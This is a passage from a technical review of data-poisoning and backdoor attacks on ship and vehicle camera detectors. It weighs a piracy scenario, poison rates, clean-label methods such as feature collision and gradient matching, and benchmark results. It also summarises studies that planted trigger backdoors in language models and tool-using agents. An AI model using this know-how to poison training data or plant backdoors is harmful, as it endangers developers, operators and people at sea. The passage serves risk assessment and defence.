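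Some conditions made the model harder to attack. No outside firm had labelled the images, which Walter and colleagues say lowers the risk of sabotage, though they add that larger future models may need outside help to create data. Neither the training set nor the finished model was public. An outsider could query the model only by watching how the vessel behaved or by intercepting the labels it sent to its operators.

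The most serious exposure was on shore, in the development environment. Once the team had access to it, they could alter the training, validation and test data together, and a backdoor they planted this way worked at sea.

The assessment covers one prototype at one date. Walter, Barrett and colleagues had already found in *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) that attacks have different effects at sea than laboratory tests suggest. In *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* (2025), Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues tested the AI, the remote operating centre and the vessel as parts of one system. This scope seems better for a remotely operated ship, because an operator who relies on the model's labels can pass on its errors.

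### The piracy scenario as a chain of assumptions

*Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection* sets out its attack in eight steps. An attacker films an approach to the target ship, makes a poisoned image for each frame, and uploads them as a new and trustworthy dataset. The developer of a collision-avoidance system trains a model on the dataset, sees high accuracy and installs the model, which works normally. A pirate then approaches by boat in a place similar to the one filmed. The model misclassifies the boat as a ferry, so the ship doesn't react to it as a boat.

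As written, Lee and Lee's steps would probably produce the opposite error. The attacker films a ferry and adds its features to pictures of boats, which keep the label "boat". In Lee and Lee's example of the method, training on a picture of a dog that carries the features of a cat leads the model to call the cat a dog. By the same logic, the poisoned pictures would lead the model to call the ferry a boat. A pirate who wants to pass for a ferry would have to film the pirate boat and add its features to pictures of ferries. The rest of this section assumes that version of the attack.

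This attack requires the developer to adopt the attacker's dataset. An unknown dataset has to compete with established ones such as SMD-Plus, though a developer who is short of ferry footage might welcome it. The attacker could instead deliver the same images through scraped web pages or a supplier, but the threat model would then have to assume that the attacker has access to those pages or that supplier.

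The poison must then work on a network that the attacker hasn't seen, and the results from Schwarzschild and colleagues on this are discouraging for the attacker. Their results are even more discouraging about whether the poison would work if the later scene differed from the filmed one. Feature collision, the method closest to Lee and Lee's example, succeeded in 92 per cent of trials in its original set-up, but in only 7 per cent when Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right. A boat under a different sky, at a different angle and half hidden by a wave differs from the filmed one far more than a flipped image differs from the original.

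But their attack targeted a single image, while the pirate in the scenario poisons every frame of a film and returns to a similar place, which should cover more views of the boat. The pirate can also choose the hour and the weather, but not the ship's exact course or the height of its camera. So the later scene has to resemble the filmed one, and nobody has measured how closely for a detector at sea.

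For the attack to cause harm, the ship must also treat a ferry differently from a boat. A sensible system would keep clear of a ferry on a collision course whichever label it assigned. The wrong label causes harm if it leads the ship to expect the ferry to turn away, or if only small craft set off a piracy alarm.

Finally, the attack works only if nothing else on board corrects the mistake. Radar would still show a craft closing on the ship, and a lookout would still see a small boat. Yoo and colleagues treat agreement between the camera classification and the AIS message as a sign that the ship has interpreted the scene correctly. A supposed ferry that transmits no AIS signal should therefore arouse suspicion, although they also warn that AIS messages are unencrypted and that attackers can fake them. Tam reports in *Securing our oceans* that systems relying on a single input, such as a camera,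 are especially vulnerable to attack.

The attack works only if the developer adopts the poisoned data, the poison transfers to an unknown network, and the ship encounters a matching scene. If each had an independent one-in-five chance (invented figures), all three would happen about once in 125 attempts, and the radar or the crew could still catch the error. The scenario is most believable for a small uncrewed vessel that has few sensors besides a camera, is out of radio contact, and uses a classifier trained on data from strangers. It is much less believable for a crewed cargo ship with a lookout on the bridge.

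### How much poison the attacker needs

Walter and colleagues cite work on targeted poisoning that needed less than 0.1 per cent of the training data. In SMD-Plus, which has 177,698 labelled objects, 0.1 per cent is about 178 objects. These would make up a larger share of a rare class than of a common one.

| Class in SMD-Plus | Objects | 178 objects as a share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel/ship | 125,872 | 0.1% |
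| Boat | 14,021 | 1.3% |
| Kayak | 3,798 | 4.7% |
| Ferry | 3,431 | 5.2% |
| Sailboat | 1,926 | 9.2% |

One SMD-Plus clip of 178 frames, or six seconds at 30 frames a second, has 505 ferry objects. It makes up 0.3 per cent of the dataset but contains 15 per cent of its ferry objects. An attacker who supplied a single clip like this would have a low poison rate but a great deal of influence over what the model learns about ferries.

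Attackers can also remove training samples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) measures an attack by the number of samples the attacker may insert or remove. All the kayaks in Kim and colleagues' training data are in one clip, so deleting that clip would remove the whole class.

### Share or number?

The poison rate would be a poor measure of risk if attacks needed a fixed number of poisoned samples, because a developer who collected ten times as much clean data would cut the rate to about a tenth and be no safer. Whether attacks need a fixed number seems to depend on the attacker's goal.

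For a general loss of quality, the share matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which they had corrupted varying shares, and compared each with a clean model of the same design. With *r* for the poison rate, the damage on clean text followed roughly

Δ ≈ C · *r*ᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. C and *a* vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. Under this rule, adding clean data dilutes the poison.

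In language models, by contrast, a backdoor can take about the same number of poisoned documents however much clean text is in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned share of the text fell from 0.0035 to 0.00016 per cent without weakening the attack. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the trigger, however many clean steps come in between.

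The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies between systems. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in a language model that operates software tools. Across 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 per cent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples.

For vision models, the best evidence on whether only the share of poisoned samples matters comes from networks that learn from captioned pictures. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) made such a network misclassify a chosen image 40 per cent of the time with three poisoned samples among 3 million. *CleanCLIP* (2023) kept 1,500 poisoned pictures while enlarging the dataset from 500,000 to 3 million, which cut the poison rate from 0.3 to 0.05 per cent. The backdoor still worked about 99 per cent of the time. *ToxicTextCLIP*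 (2025) kept the rate constant while the dataset grew. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off, whereas it should have stayed flat if only the share mattered.

Results for ordinary image classifiers are less consistent. Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the share of poisoned images at 1 per cent while changing the size of the training set. Attack success varied with size, but not in the same way for every attack, so neither the share nor the number of poisoned images alone predicted success.

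Several recent tests found that low rates fail:

- In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), some attacks at a 1 per cent rate reached only 40 to 70 per cent success, and lower rates generally didn't work.
- *BackdoorVLM* (2025) took image triggers that had done badly at 1 per cent and found them reliable at about 5 per cent.
- *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of zero at 0.1 per cent.

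These results are consistent with an attack needing a fixed number of poisoned samples. Lowering the poisoning rate on a dataset of constant size also reduces the number of poisoned samples, so either change could explain the failure. The results do show that a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed.

Class balance also affects how much data an attacker needs to poison. *RPP* (2026) reports preliminary results in which poisoning 0.3 per cent of an extremely unbalanced dataset gave an attack success rate of over 95 per cent. SMD-Plus is also unbalanced, with 37 vessels for every ferry, so a ship developer should take that result more seriously than the failures at 1 per cent.

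None of these experiments used a ship detector. In video, 178 poisoned frames of the same boat over six seconds may teach the model little more than a handful of separate photographs would. A threat model for ship data should therefore state the limit as a number of objects, the number of clips they come from, and their share of both the class and the whole set.

### Known incidents

None of the maritime studies discussed so far documents the poisoning of a ship's model in service. Lee and Lee call their scenario hypothetical, and Walter and colleagues attacked a model with its owner's consent. Carlini and colleagues searched two large datasets of web images for pictures that had changed after their domain changed owners. They found no sign of an attack in either dataset. In one, a single domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

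Walter and colleagues cite Microsoft's Tay chatbot as one of the earliest cases of people manipulating an AI through its continuous learning. They also cite a survey of AI operators which suggests that other kinds of attack may already have happened.

The lack of reported maritime cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. The sources are research papers rather than accident records, few ships yet sail without a crew, and an investigator would probably mistake a successful targeted attack for an ordinary misidentification.

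### A completed threat model

The example below is for an invented, uncrewed cargo ship that operators steer from shore. Its developer fine-tuned a public detector on SMD-Plus, scraped images, and footage from the ship's fleet.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A camera detector whose labels set the passing distance and decide whether the operator gets an alert |
| Attacker | A criminal group with a small boat and a modest budget, and nobody inside the company |
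| Goal | The model reads the group's boat as a ferry during one approach |
| Harm | The ship expects the boat to turn away, and the operator learns of it too late |
| Knowledge | The public weights and SMD-Plus, but not the finished model or the developer's own images |
| Access | Can publish images or a whole dataset, and can sail past the fleet's cameras; can't edit stored files or labels |
| Limits | 178 added ferry objects from one or two clips (0.1% of all objects, about 5% of ferries), with labels that look correct and no pixel value changed by more than 8 out of 255 |
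| Would sea trials reveal it? | No, unless the group's boat or a close double takes part |
| What must go right for the attacker | The developer uses the images, the poison works on an unfamiliar network, and the real approach resembles the poisoned one |
| What could still stop it | Radar shows a craft closing, the supposed ferry sends no AIS signal, or the operator looks at the video while the link holds |
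| Left to separate threat models | Insiders, stolen accounts, poisoned weights, backdoors, test-time attacks |
| Revise when | The developer takes on a new data supplier, changes the starting weights, or gives the label more influence over steering |

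## Poisoning methods and the accuracy losses they cause

Under the threat model above, the attacker can alter 178 ferry objects, but the labels must look correct and no pixel can change by more than 8 out of 255. Whether that is enough depends on the poisoning method. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten equal classes, including "ship", so random guessing scores 10 per cent. Each attack is measured by clean accuracy, which a developer can see, and by attack success rate, which only the attacker knows to measure. All perturbation budgets in this section are on the 0-to-255 scale.

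### Flipped labels

The simplest poisoner leaves the images alone and changes their labels. Suppose the attacker picks a share *r* of the boats at random and relabels them "ferry". Those boats look like all the others, so a model that doesn't memorise individual pictures has to give every boat the same probability *p* of being a boat. Its average loss on the boats is

−(1 − *r*) ln *p* − *r* ln(1 − *p*)

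which is lowest at *p* = 1 − *r*. If the attacker flips a fifth of the labels, the model gives "boat" a probability of 0.8 and still answers "boat". In this idealised case, the attacker has to flip more than half of the labels to change the answer.

Validation would reveal the problem well before that. With correct validation labels, the loss on each boat would be −ln 0.8, or 0.22, compared with nearly zero for a confident model. If the attacker has also flipped a fifth of the validation labels, the model's predictions will differ from a fifth of them. Flipping more than half of the boats' training labels makes the model classify boats as ferries, but recall for boats collapses on any validation set with correct labels.

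A person can also find flipped labels by inspecting the images. Relabelling a tenth of the boats in SMD-Plus as ferries would take 1,402 changes, or 0.8 per cent of the dataset. Boats would then make up 29 per cent of the objects labelled "ferry", and a reviewer who checked 20 of those labels at random would expect to find about six boats. The attacker would gain very little, since the model would still favour "boat" over "ferry" by nine to one.

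Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker who controls the labels can target a specific image by adding it to the training set with the wrong label. The network then memorises the wrong answer for that image. One image in 50,000 should hardly change the validation score. But the attacker needs write access to the labels, and anyone who opens the file will see, for example, a boat labelled as a ferry. The other methods in this section are largely meant to avoid those two problems.

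### Small changes to almost every image

An attacker who can edit pixels but not labels can try to make the images useless for training. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposed this as a way for people to protect their own photographs from companies that scrape them. The method adds "error-minimising" noise, which reverses the aim of a test-time attack. FGSM and PGD look for the change that raises the loss most, whereas here the attacker solves

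minimise L(θ, x + δ, y) over both θ and δ, subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε

by alternately training a network for a while and adjusting the noise to lower the loss further. When the victim later trains on these images, the noise already gives the label away. The loss drops quickly, the gradients shrink, and the network learns to read the noise and not the boats. Clean test images don't contain the noise, so the network is reduced to guessing.

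A related method, targeted adversarial poisoning, uses ordinary adversarial examples as training data. The attacker alters each boat image until an already trained model classifies it as a ferry, but keeps the label "boat". A new network trained on these images learns to associate ferry-like features with the label "boat", so it misclassifies clean images of ferries as boats.

An attacker who alters the whole training set can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) reports an accuracy of 94.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 after clean training and between 10 and 27 per cent under a range of such methods. The effect depends heavily on the size of the pixel changes. In *Deferred Poisoning* (2026), He, Tian and colleagues reran error-minimising noise on VGG16, a common network design, whose clean accuracy was 89 per cent. Accuracy was 87 per cent with a pixel-change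 budget of 3, 83 per cent with a budget of 5 and 27 per cent with a budget of 8. When they switched to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a version of the noise meant to be sturdier had almost no effect on the same network, with accuracy at 95 per cent on clean data and 93 per cent at all three budgets.

The accuracy loss also depends on how the victim trains the model. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) found that most of these methods reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10 per cent with the usual starting learning rate of 0.1. With smaller learning rates and early stopping (ending training before the validation score gets worse), all of them left the victim with much higher accuracy, in some cases above 60 per cent. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) likewise reports that a modified training procedure overcomes the noise, although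 only some kinds of image augmentation do. Results close to chance therefore apply to a victim who trains in a standard way to the end and doesn't respond to changes in the validation score.

Few attackers can alter every image, and the damage shrinks quickly if they miss some. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) measured this decline on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16. The networks used adversarial training, which weakens the attack somewhat, so these figures are not directly comparable with those above. The last column gives the accuracy after training on the untouched images alone.

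| Share of images altered | Accuracy, all images used | Accuracy, altered images left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.5% | – |
| 20% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| 60% | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| 80% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| 100% | 42.0% | – |

When up to 80 per cent of the images are altered, training on the altered images gives slightly higher accuracy than leaving them out. The network can't use the noise to classify the remaining clean images, so it still has to learn what the objects look like. The attack does about as much damage as deleting the images, and deleting a few per cent of a large dataset barely lowers accuracy. Adversarial training also nearly cancelled the effect of targeted adversarial poisoning, keeping accuracy at 87.6 per cent even when every image was altered.

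There are exceptions. Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), cited by Shafahi and colleagues, reduced accuracy by 11 per cent by changing 3 per cent of the training data. An attacker can also target a single class, as *Unlearnable Examples* did with the birds in CIFAR-10. Altering every ferry in SMD-Plus would take little work, and if this had the same effect as deleting them, the model would never learn the class, though overall accuracy would barely change. In *AutoDetect*, a study of military object detectors, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) expect extensive testing to reveal a model that fails on a whole class.

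### Feature collision and the last layer

A targeted attacker wants a subtler result, with one picture misread and everything else unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues' method, feature collision, starts with a target image *t*, such as the boat that should pass for a ferry, and a base image *b* from the class it should pass for. The poisoned image *p* is the *x* that solves

minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

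where f(x) is the image's position in feature space, just before the final layer. The first term pulls the poison towards the boat in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the ferry picture, and β sets how strictly. The computer alternates between the two, first taking a small gradient step towards the target's features and then moving the pixels part of the way back to the base image. The result looks like a ferry to an annotator, who correctly labels it "ferry", but the network sees something like the boat.

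Suppose the developer now retrains only the last layer, a common shortcut when data are scarce. The features are frozen, and the last layer computes a score s(x) = w · f(x) + c, which is positive for "ferry". Training adjusts *w* and *c* until the poison gets a positive score, as its label demands. The target's score then can't be much lower:

s(t) ≥ s(p) − ‖w‖ · ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

The attacker has already made the last distance tiny, and the developer's training can't change it because f is frozen. If the poison's score exceeds the product on the right, the classifier must label the boat a ferry.

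Shafahi and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on a network that told dogs from fish. They retrained its last layer on 1,800 clean images and one poisoned one, and repeated the experiment for each of 1,099 targets. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6 per cent in the wrong answer. It also worked when they limited the pixel changes to 2. Accuracy on clean images, originally 99.5 per cent, fell by an average of 0.2 points, or about two test images, and by 0.4 points at worst. But the conditions were ideal for the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit every label, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that a perfect success rate is not generally possible.

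Retraining the whole network removes the guarantee, because the feature extractor f can change. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the early layers adjusted until the poisoned frog was back among the frogs in feature space, while the target aeroplane stayed among the aeroplanes, so one poison was no longer enough. They got around this by blending a copy of the target, at 30 per cent opacity, into 50 different base images, so that the network could no longer easily separate the poisons from the target. This attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. When the target was an aeroplane and the poisons were frogs, it succeeded for 53 per cent of random targets and 70 per cent of the targets that the clean network was least sure about. A boat that looks a bit like a ferry is therefore an easier target than a typical boat.

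*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes an attack on networks that the attacker hasn't seen. The attack, called convex polytope, surrounds the target in feature space with several poisons instead of placing them on top of it. If the final layer labels all the surrounding points "ferry", it must also give that label to anything between them, so the attack tolerates larger differences between the victim's feature space and the attacker's.

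### Gradient matching for models trained from scratch

Feature collision needs a feature space that exists before the poisoned training begins, which a developer who starts from random parameters doesn't have. *MetaPoison* (2020) claimed the first clean-label success against networks trained this way, by simulating a few steps of the victim's training and adjusting the poison accordingly. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) reported that this simulation took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, and replaced it with a method that needs less.

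They start from the gradient that the attacker would like the victim to follow, which is the one for the target boat with the label "ferry":

g_t = ∇L(θ, x_t, "ferry")

The victim will never compute it, since that image isn't in the training set. But the attacker can alter some ferry pictures, correctly labelled, until their combined gradient g_p points in nearly the same direction. The attack minimises

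1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A training step along −g_p changes the attacker's loss by roughly −η (g_t · g_p), where η is the learning rate. Whenever the product is positive, a step that helps the network recognise the altered ferries also pushes it towards calling the boat a ferry. The gradients cover all the parameters, not just those of the last layer.

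The attacker computes the poison on one fully trained network and hopes that the alignment holds for the victim's parameters, which change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues found that with the poison in place the alignment stayed positive on average for the whole training run, whereas on clean data it turned negative. On CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of images poisoned and a budget of 16, success fell from 100 to 32.5 per cent when the victim augmented the training images with random flips and crops. It recovered to 91 per cent when the attacker used the same augmentation while preparing the poison.

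The more impressive test used ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Poisoning 0.05 per cent of them with a pixel budget of 8 worked for eight of only ten targets, with one ResNet-18 network, another common design, trained for each. That is half the poison rate in the ship's threat model, with the same pixel budget. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, but the attacker knew the network's design. When Geiping and colleagues uploaded poisoned ImageNet data to a Google service that trains models by undisclosed methods, the wrong label came first in one run out of five, even with 0.1 per cent of the images poisoned and a budget of 32.

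They report that validation accuracy is unaffected.

### Backdoors, visible and hidden

Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, the classic backdoor, in 2017. The attacker stamps a small pattern, the trigger, on some training images and gives them a false label. The network learns the trigger easily because it looks the same in every poisoned image, while boats and ferries vary. Shafahi and colleagues cite another backdoor from 2017 that needed only about 50 training examples.

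He and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of backdoor. BadNets succeeded in 95 per cent of cases and lowered accuracy on clean images from 89 to 83 per cent. An attack that varies the trigger from image to image succeeded in 87 per cent of cases, and one that slightly warps the image succeeded in 58 per cent. Both left clean accuracy at 84 per cent. These losses of five or six points are larger than one would expect from backdoors, which are usually described as invisible, but a developer would notice them only by comparing the model with one trained on clean data.

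A reviewer can spot the false labels in BadNets, but two later designs avoid them. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker first uses PGD to make ferry pictures hard for a network to recognise, then adds the trigger and keeps the label "ferry". The network can't learn much from the altered pictures, so it relies on the trigger. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, which uses feature collision, the attacker puts the trigger on a picture of a boat, then alters ferry pictures until they match it in feature space. The trigger never appears in the training set, and the attacker shows it only to the trained model.

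The success of both the hidden-trigger and clean-label attacks depends on the size of the trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 69 per cent of trials with a patch 8 pixels square, which covers a sixteenth of a picture 32 pixels square, but in only 20 per cent with a patch 3 pixels square. The patch's design also matters. When the clean-label attack used the hidden-trigger attack's patch, its success rate fell from 86 to 2 per cent.

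### The 2021 benchmark

By 2020 most of these methods had high success rates, but the researchers who developed each method had chosen the network, training settings and targets used to test it. In a benchmark presented at a 2021 conference, Schwarzschild and colleagues changed such choices one at a time for four of the attacks. "Standard training" in the table means the ordinary gradient descent described earlier, with normalised pixel values and randomly flipped and cropped images.

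| Attack | Original set-up | Standard training | ResNet-18 as the victim | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 80% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 59% |

Every attack becomes almost ineffective in at least one column, though the column isn't the same for all of them. (The paper's main text gives 19 per cent, not 12, for convex polytope with standard training.) The changes to the set-ups are ones a developer would probably make anyway, and none amounts to a defence.

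Dataset size mattered just as much, even at a fixed poison rate. As the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6 to 92 per cent.

To compare the attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested them all on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent poison, a budget of 8 and 100 random targets. In the first test, the developer retrains only the last layer. Bullseye polytope, a variant that aims to put the target in the middle of the poisons, succeeded in 85 per cent of trials when the attacker had the victim's network, and no other attack succeeded in more than 33 per cent. When the victim used a different network, no attack reached 10 per cent. In the second test, where the developer trains from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 26 per cent of trials and no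 other attack in more than 3 per cent.

Some of the lowest figures probably reflect no effect. A clean ResNet-18 misclassifies about 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model would give about 0.6 per cent of targets the attacker's label without any poison.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can partly compensate by preparing the poison on several network designs at once. With a tenth of the images poisoned, this raised the success rate of feature collision on unfamiliar networks from 17 to 69 per cent. Geiping and colleagues did the same with gradient matching, poisoning 1 per cent of the images, and its success rate on the network where it had worked least well rose from 7 or 8 per cent to 35 per cent. Their average over three networks on the benchmark was 41 per cent. The ranking of attacks isn't stable.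 On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded 44 per cent of the time against networks trained from scratch, compared with 32 per cent for gradient matching, though each attack had only 25 trials.

In most later results too, the outcome depends on the set-up. In the 2025 and 2026 tests described under the threat model, image backdoors did badly at poisoning rates of 1 per cent or less, which is closer to the benchmark's results than to those of the original papers. Liezenga and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in an object detector, but they had to poison a substantial part of the data and so doubted its practical use. Gradient matching on ImageNet remains the best evidence that an attack can succeed with a few hundred subtly altered images.

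### Making a model fragile

The attack that He and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 uses the small pixel changes of unlearnable examples but aims to preserve accuracy on clean images. The poisoned model is meant to fail when a test-time attack or ordinary camera noise slightly alters an image. The attack needs neither a trigger nor a chosen target.

The method works on the curvature of the loss. For a small disturbance h to an image x,

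L(x + h) ≈ L(x) + g · h + ½ hᵀHh

where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and H, the Hessian, is a table of how fast each entry of that gradient changes as each pixel changes. A well-trained model has a gradient close to zero on its training images, so the last term dominates. In one dimension, with a disturbance of 0.1, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01, but a curvature of 200 raises it by 1. Both models have the same loss on the undisturbed image, and a validation set of clean images can't tell them apart.

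He and colleagues alternate between two steps. They train a network of their own on the original and altered images together, so that it stays accurate on both. Then they hold the network fixed and change each image, within the budget, to minimise

L(θ, x + δ, y) − tr(HᵀH)

The last term is the sum of the squared entries of H, so subtracting it rewards high curvature. Computing H in full takes about 8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but a shortcut that multiplies H by a single vector cuts this to 0.008 seconds.

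Poisoning with a budget of only 3 greatly increased fragility. He and colleagues attacked VGG16 with FGSM at a budget of 1, the smallest possible change to a stored pixel value. The clean model classified 65 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the poisoned model 14 per cent. Under random Gaussian noise, the clean model classified 80 per cent correctly and the poisoned model 45 per cent.

The claim that the model otherwise performs normally holds on TinyImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy stayed within a point of the original for all three networks, and ResNet-18 scored 72 per cent with and without the poison. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 fell from 89 to 75 per cent and two other networks lost five points each. A developer who expected 89 per cent would investigate a score of 75. The clean models were also rather weak. The clean ResNet-18 scored 81 per cent on CIFAR-10,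 whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues got 95 per cent from the same design with standard augmentation, and a better-trained model might respond differently to the poison.

The attack also needs a great deal of access, as He and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the entire training set. An earlier version of the paper, *Deferred Poisoning* (2024), reports tests of smaller shares on VGG16. Poisoning 20 per cent of the images had little effect. At 60 per cent, clean accuracy was 86 per cent, only three points below normal, and the smallest disturbance that could fool the model was a little over half its usual size. So the attack is stealthiest at intermediate rates, but these are hundreds of times higher than the 0.1 per cent in the ship's threat model. The attack would suit a dishonest supplier of a whole dataset better than someone who secretly adds images to one.

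Natural disturbances are the main concern for a ship because spray, haze and low light reach the camera without an attacker's help. He et al. mention fog and rain as possible triggers but tested only artificial noise. Still, a developer who validated a model with a weather trigger on clear-weather footage could easily approve it.

### The results side by side

The attacks that do the most visible damage are the easiest to catch and require control of nearly all the data. The hardest attacks to notice change clean accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point and can work with one poisoned image in two thousand. A high validation score is therefore good evidence against crude indiscriminate poisoning but almost no evidence against a targeted attack. Zhu likewise notes that overall performance can't reveal clean-label attacks. Backdoors fall in between, since those tested by He and colleagues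 reduced accuracy by several percentage points.

The table gives ε on the 0-to-255 scale. A dash means that the figure doesn't apply or that the test was about something else.

| Method and test | Tested by | Poison rate | ε | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | He and colleagues | 100% | 3 | 89% → 87% | – |
| The same | He and colleagues | 100% | 8 | 89% → 27% | – |
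| Error-minimising noise, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | *Robust Unlearnable Examples* | 20% | 16 | 89.5% → 89.5% | – |
| Feature collision, dogs and fish, last layer only | Shafahi and colleagues | 0.06% (one image) | 2, or a penalty instead of a limit | 99.5% → 99.3% | 100% |
| Feature collision with faint overlay, CIFAR-10, whole network retrained | Shafahi and colleagues | 0.1% | Overlay at 30% opacity | No noticeable loss | About 60% |
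| Feature collision, CIFAR-10, from scratch | Schwarzschild and colleagues | 1% | 8 | – | 1.3% |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet, from scratch | Geiping and colleagues | 0.05% | 8 | No noticeable loss | 80% |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10, from scratch | Schwarzschild and colleagues | 1% | 8 | – | 26% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | He and colleagues | – | Visible patch | 89% → 83% | 95% |
| Clean-label backdoor, CIFAR-10, original set-up | Schwarzschild and colleagues | 1% | 16, plus patch | – | 86% |
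| Clean-label backdoor, CIFAR-10, benchmark rules | Schwarzschild and colleagues | 1% | 8, plus patch | – | 1% |
| Fragility attack, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | He and colleagues | 100% | 3 | 89% → 75% | Accuracy under FGSM: 65% → 14% |
| Fragility attack, TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | He and colleagues | 100% | 3 | 72% → 72% | – |

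## Poisoning experiments on ship and vehicle detectors

Nearly all the success rates above come from classifiers, whereas a ship's camera feeds a detector. Liezenga and colleagues argue that poisoning methods for classifiers don't transfer directly to detectors, and they know of only a few methods designed for the latter.

### What a poisoned detector can get wrong

A detector learns from an image and a label file, which lists a box and a name for each object. An attacker who can edit both the images and the label files can therefore teach the model any kind of wrong answer. In a simplified form of the notation that Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, use for backdoors, the victim's training solves

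minimise over θ: Σ L(θ, x, Y) over clean images + Σ L(θ, T(x), η(Y)) over poisoned images

Here Y is the correct list for image x, T adds the trigger to the image, and η, the attacker's edit to the list, determines the fault.

| Fault | Edit to the label file | Possible result at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden object | Delete the boat's entry | The ship carries on as if the water were clear |
| Invented object | Add an entry where there is only water | The ship stops or turns for nothing |
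| Moved box | Shift or resize the boat's box | The ship misjudges the boat's bearing or distance |
| Changed class | Replace "boat" with "ferry" | The ship leaves the wrong distance and raises no alert |

A moved box sounds like the mildest of these faults, but it can matter a lot if the ship estimates distance from the image. For a level camera at height H above the water, the distance to a boat is roughly

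d = fH / v

where v is the number of pixels between the horizon and the bottom of the boat's box, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree view across an image 640 pixels wide, which makes f about 554, and sits 5 metres above the water. A boat 500 metres away then appears 5.5 pixels below the horizon. If the model places the box 2.8 pixels too high, the estimate doubles to about a kilometre. For a box 20 pixels wide and 10 high, the IoU is still 0.56, so mAP(0.5) would count the box as correct.

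*Attacking by Aligning* (2023) describes clean-label detector backdoors for attackers who can alter some of the training images but can't edit the label files. Each image must still show as many objects as its label file lists, so the attacker can't paint out a boat and leave its box behind. The attacker aims to make the detector miss an object or report one that isn't there, while keeping its mAP on clean images close to normal.

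The trigger doesn't have to be a painted pattern. Walter and colleagues cite one attack that uses rotated ordinary objects as triggers, and another that uses a combination of object classes and changes only the labels. At sea, that combination might be a kayak next to a buoy. A reviewer checking the images for strange panels would miss these triggers.

### Lee and Lee's two clips

The piracy scenario comes from the best-known poisoning experiment on a ship detector. In *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, Lee and Lee trained a YOLOv5 detector on SMD-Plus with poisons made using Poison Frogs, the feature collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues. The detector had an overall mAP(0.5) of 0.858, a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.797. They then ran it on two clips from the Singapore dataset.

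| Clip | Frames | Not detected | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVI_1469_VIS | 528 | 2 | 0 |
| MVI_1470_VIS | 168 | 0 | 168 |

Lee and Lee conclude that the model mistook boats for ferries because of the poisoning. The results table identifies the clips only by file name. Presumably the shorter clip supplied the targets, since the model got every frame wrong, and the longer one served as a comparison. If so, the test used the same frames the attacker had prepared for, and fooling the model on those is easier than fooling it when the boat returns on another day.

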